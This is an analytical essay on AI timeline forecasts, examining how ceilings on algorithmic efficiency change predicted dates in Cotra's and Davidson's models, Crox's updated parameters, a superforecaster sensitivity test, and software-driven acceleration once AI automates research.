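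Suppose that affordable compute grows 3.6× a year from 2020 to 2030 and then at Cotra's long-run rate of 0.13 OOM a year, while algorithms keep improving 3× a year. Under the Long horizon hypothesis, the crossing comes after about 18 years without a ceiling. If algorithms can improve by at most 4 OOM, they reach that ceiling before 2030, and 5.4 OOM of the gap remains in 2030. Compute growth alone takes another 42 years to close it, for a total of 52. The ceiling therefore delays the crossing by 34 years, compared with five years under steady growth.

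That calculation probably exaggerates the effect, because algorithmic progress may itself depend on compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses this equation for the algorithmic multiplier A:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, λ measures how much extra experimental compute helps, and β measures how much harder further progress becomes as algorithms improve. A can grow at a steady percentage rate only if E grows too, and A's growth rate is then λ/β times E's. If growth in experimental compute slows along with growth in training compute, algorithmic progress also slows.

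If algorithmic progress slowed in the same proportion as compute after 2030, the crossing without a ceiling would come after about 29 years instead of 18. With the 4-OOM ceiling it would still come after 52 years, so the ceiling would add a delay of about 23 years instead of 34. Algorithmic progress might take some years to slow, in which case the delay would be between 23 and 34 years.

### What changed in the updated forecasts

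Alexander assesses the 2020 forecast by comparing growth rates. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6× a year, but Epoch AI's data gave 10.7×, the product of 3.6× more physical compute and 3.0× better algorithms. The two 3.6× figures match by coincidence. He adds that when Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the forecast date for artificial general intelligence was 2030.

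Crox's own account is more complicated. He compares about 2.5× a year in Davidson's original settings with about 12×, and he changed the compute requirement as well as the growth rates. The model's dates for AI that can do all economically valuable tasks were:

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
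| Both | late 2028 |

Crox then built three scenarios, two of which include a slowdown in growth. They gave dates from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030. The faster growth rates that Alexander emphasises account for only about half of the change. The rest comes from lowering the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, counted with 2022 algorithms.

The lower requirement has weaker support than the growth rates. Crox assumed that the best systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, and estimated that the most capable of them took about 10^27 effective FLOP to train. Davidson had guessed that going from 1% to 100% automation takes 6 orders of magnitude more effective compute, which puts full automation at about 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP. Crox cites tests in which AI systems matched human researchers on tasks lasting a few hours, but admits that the 2.5% is hard to ground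 in data. He estimated the size of OpenAI's o1 model from its price.

*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* argues that estimating the requirement was the hard part of the forecast, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. In Crox's results, lowering the requirement alone moves the date by eight years, which supports the claim that the requirement matters a great deal but doesn't show that the new figure is right.

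Crox's list of changed parameters doesn't include an efficiency ceiling. This probably made little difference to his date. Improvement of 3× a year from 2022 to late 2028 adds up to a little over 3 OOM, so in a model where progress stops suddenly, any ceiling above that would not change the date. Using the same rate in Cotra's table would give a different result, because her 2-OOM ceilings would stop progress well before 2028.

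### Published sensitivity tests

Hadshar's post describes a test with outside forecasts. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks with 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Some of the questions resembled inputs to Cotra's model, so Hadshar and the institute could replace her numbers with the superforecasters' medians:

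| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for spending on the largest run to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2050 | about 2090 |

The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but their slower growth in compute outweighed it. They also started from a smaller training run, expecting the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million, while Cotra expected $1 billion for 2025. Because they also assumed a higher price for compute, their largest run used about 1/150 as much compute as hers.

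By 2023, the superforecasters' spending and price forecasts had already turned out too pessimistic, so 2090 is not a credible date. They didn't believe the model either. With their inputs, it gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when the institute asked them directly, their median answer was 3.75%.

The test does show how much a ceiling can matter when compute grows slowly. The tournament had no question about ceilings, so the model kept Cotra's. With the superforecasters' price and spending trends, affordable compute grows by only 0.11 OOM a year, so wherever a ceiling delays the crossing, each extra OOM of efficiency gains it allowed would bring the crossing forward by about nine years.

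Since the tournament asked about image recognition, Hadshar tried lengthening the halving time from 1.6 to 2.7 years to allow for slower progress on a transformative model. The outputs hardly changed. The ceilings may also explain this seemingly reassuring result. Over 65 years, either halving time would give more than the 5 OOM that Cotra allowed for even the Evolution hypothesis. If every path has reached its ceiling by 2090, a forecast for that year can't be very sensitive to the rate. It could still be sensitive to the ceiling, which Hadshar didn't vary in this test.

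Cotra's own test without incremental algorithmic progress amounts to setting every ceiling to zero. It lowered her probability for 2100 by about 20 percentage points, which is the most that lower ceilings could reduce it. The test doesn't cover higher ceilings combined with faster progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, argued that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single fixed values instead of distributions for core inputs such as algorithmic efficiency. The same criticism applies to the ceilings. In the Long horizon example, at 3× a year, 2 OOM of room gives a crossing after 23 years and 8 OOM gives 14.5. A forecaster who finds both plausible should report that range, because using only the average of 5 OOM gives 18 years and hides the uncertainty.

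An error in the starting requirement can have little effect on the forecast date. Cotra's requirements are only loosely tied to 2020, a problem that the commenter David Schneider-Joseph also raised, according to *Open Thread 422*. Suppose that her Long horizon estimate describes methods from before 2020, and that algorithms had already gained 1 OOM by 2020. The true gap in 2020 was then 14 OOM, and only 3 of the 4 OOM of room remained. The crossing comes about a year earlier without a ceiling, but doesn't move with the ceiling, because D − m is still 11. When a ceiling limits the forecast, only the lowest possible requirement matters, so the modeller doesn't need to know how much of the improvement has already happened.

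### Ceilings when AI does the research

In the models discussed so far, the ceiling affects only when the compute requirement falls within the budget. In models where AI automates AI research, it also limits a feedback loop. Better software makes AI researchers more productive, and they then improve the software further, until it reaches the ceiling.

A simple version has a fixed stock of chips and AI systems that do all the research, with their output proportional to the efficiency of their software. If returns to research, r, are above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. Crox kept Davidson's value of 1.25, at which each doubling takes about 87% as long as the one before. If the first takes two months, the time for an infinite number of doublings adds up to only 15.5 months:

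2 / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 15.5

Software can't become infinitely efficient, so the model needs a ceiling. If r stays at 1.25 until progress suddenly stops, the acceleration lasts about 14.5 months with a 6-OOM ceiling and almost 15.5 months with a 16-OOM ceiling. The higher ceiling adds only about a month, but the final software is ten billion times more efficient than it would be under the lower ceiling.

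Ten OOM of progress in one month is hard to believe, and Davidson and Houlden avoid results like this by making returns fall as software approaches its limits. The ceiling then affects the acceleration long before software gets near it. If r starts at 1.25 and falls linearly to zero as the room for improvement runs out, it drops below 1 once algorithms have used a fifth of that room, and from then on each doubling takes longer than the last. Progress speeds up for only 1.2 OOM if there are 6 OOM of room, and for 3.2 OOM if there are 16.

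Davidson and Houlden, using their range of 6 to 16 OOM, estimated a probability of about 60% that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% for more than ten years. Whether the jump is three years or ten depends in large part on the ceiling. If a normal year of progress multiplies effective compute by 10.7, ten years' worth is about 10 OOM. With only 6 OOM of room, software could provide three years' worth but not ten, however high the returns to research are.

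The updated version of Davidson's model also suggests that a ceiling affects the date of full automation less than what follows. Crox reports that algorithmic efficiency jumps by 6 to 7 OOM in the two years around full automation, and that about three-quarters of the capability growth in those two years comes after full automation. He estimates that the feedback behind this jump brings full automation forward by only one or two years. If the ceiling were 5 OOM above the 2022 level, ordinary progress would have used about 3 OOM by 2028, leaving at most about 2 OOM for the jump. Full automation might arrive only slightly later, but later AI systems would be far less capable than in Crox's version.

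The two uses may also need different ceilings, because the crossing date depends on how far efficiency can improve downwards, while an acceleration depends on how far it can improve upwards. According to Open Philanthropy's summary of Davidson's 2023 report, his framework covers improvements within current machine learning but not new algorithmic paradigms. A ceiling for that model should therefore exclude new paradigms too, even though AI researchers might discover them.

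All of this assumes that more research labour is enough to keep algorithms improving. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models experimental compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, so with a fixed stock of chips, progress slows over time no matter how many AI researchers there are or how good they become. An acceleration might then never start, in which case a ceiling of 6 OOM would have much the same effect as one of 16.
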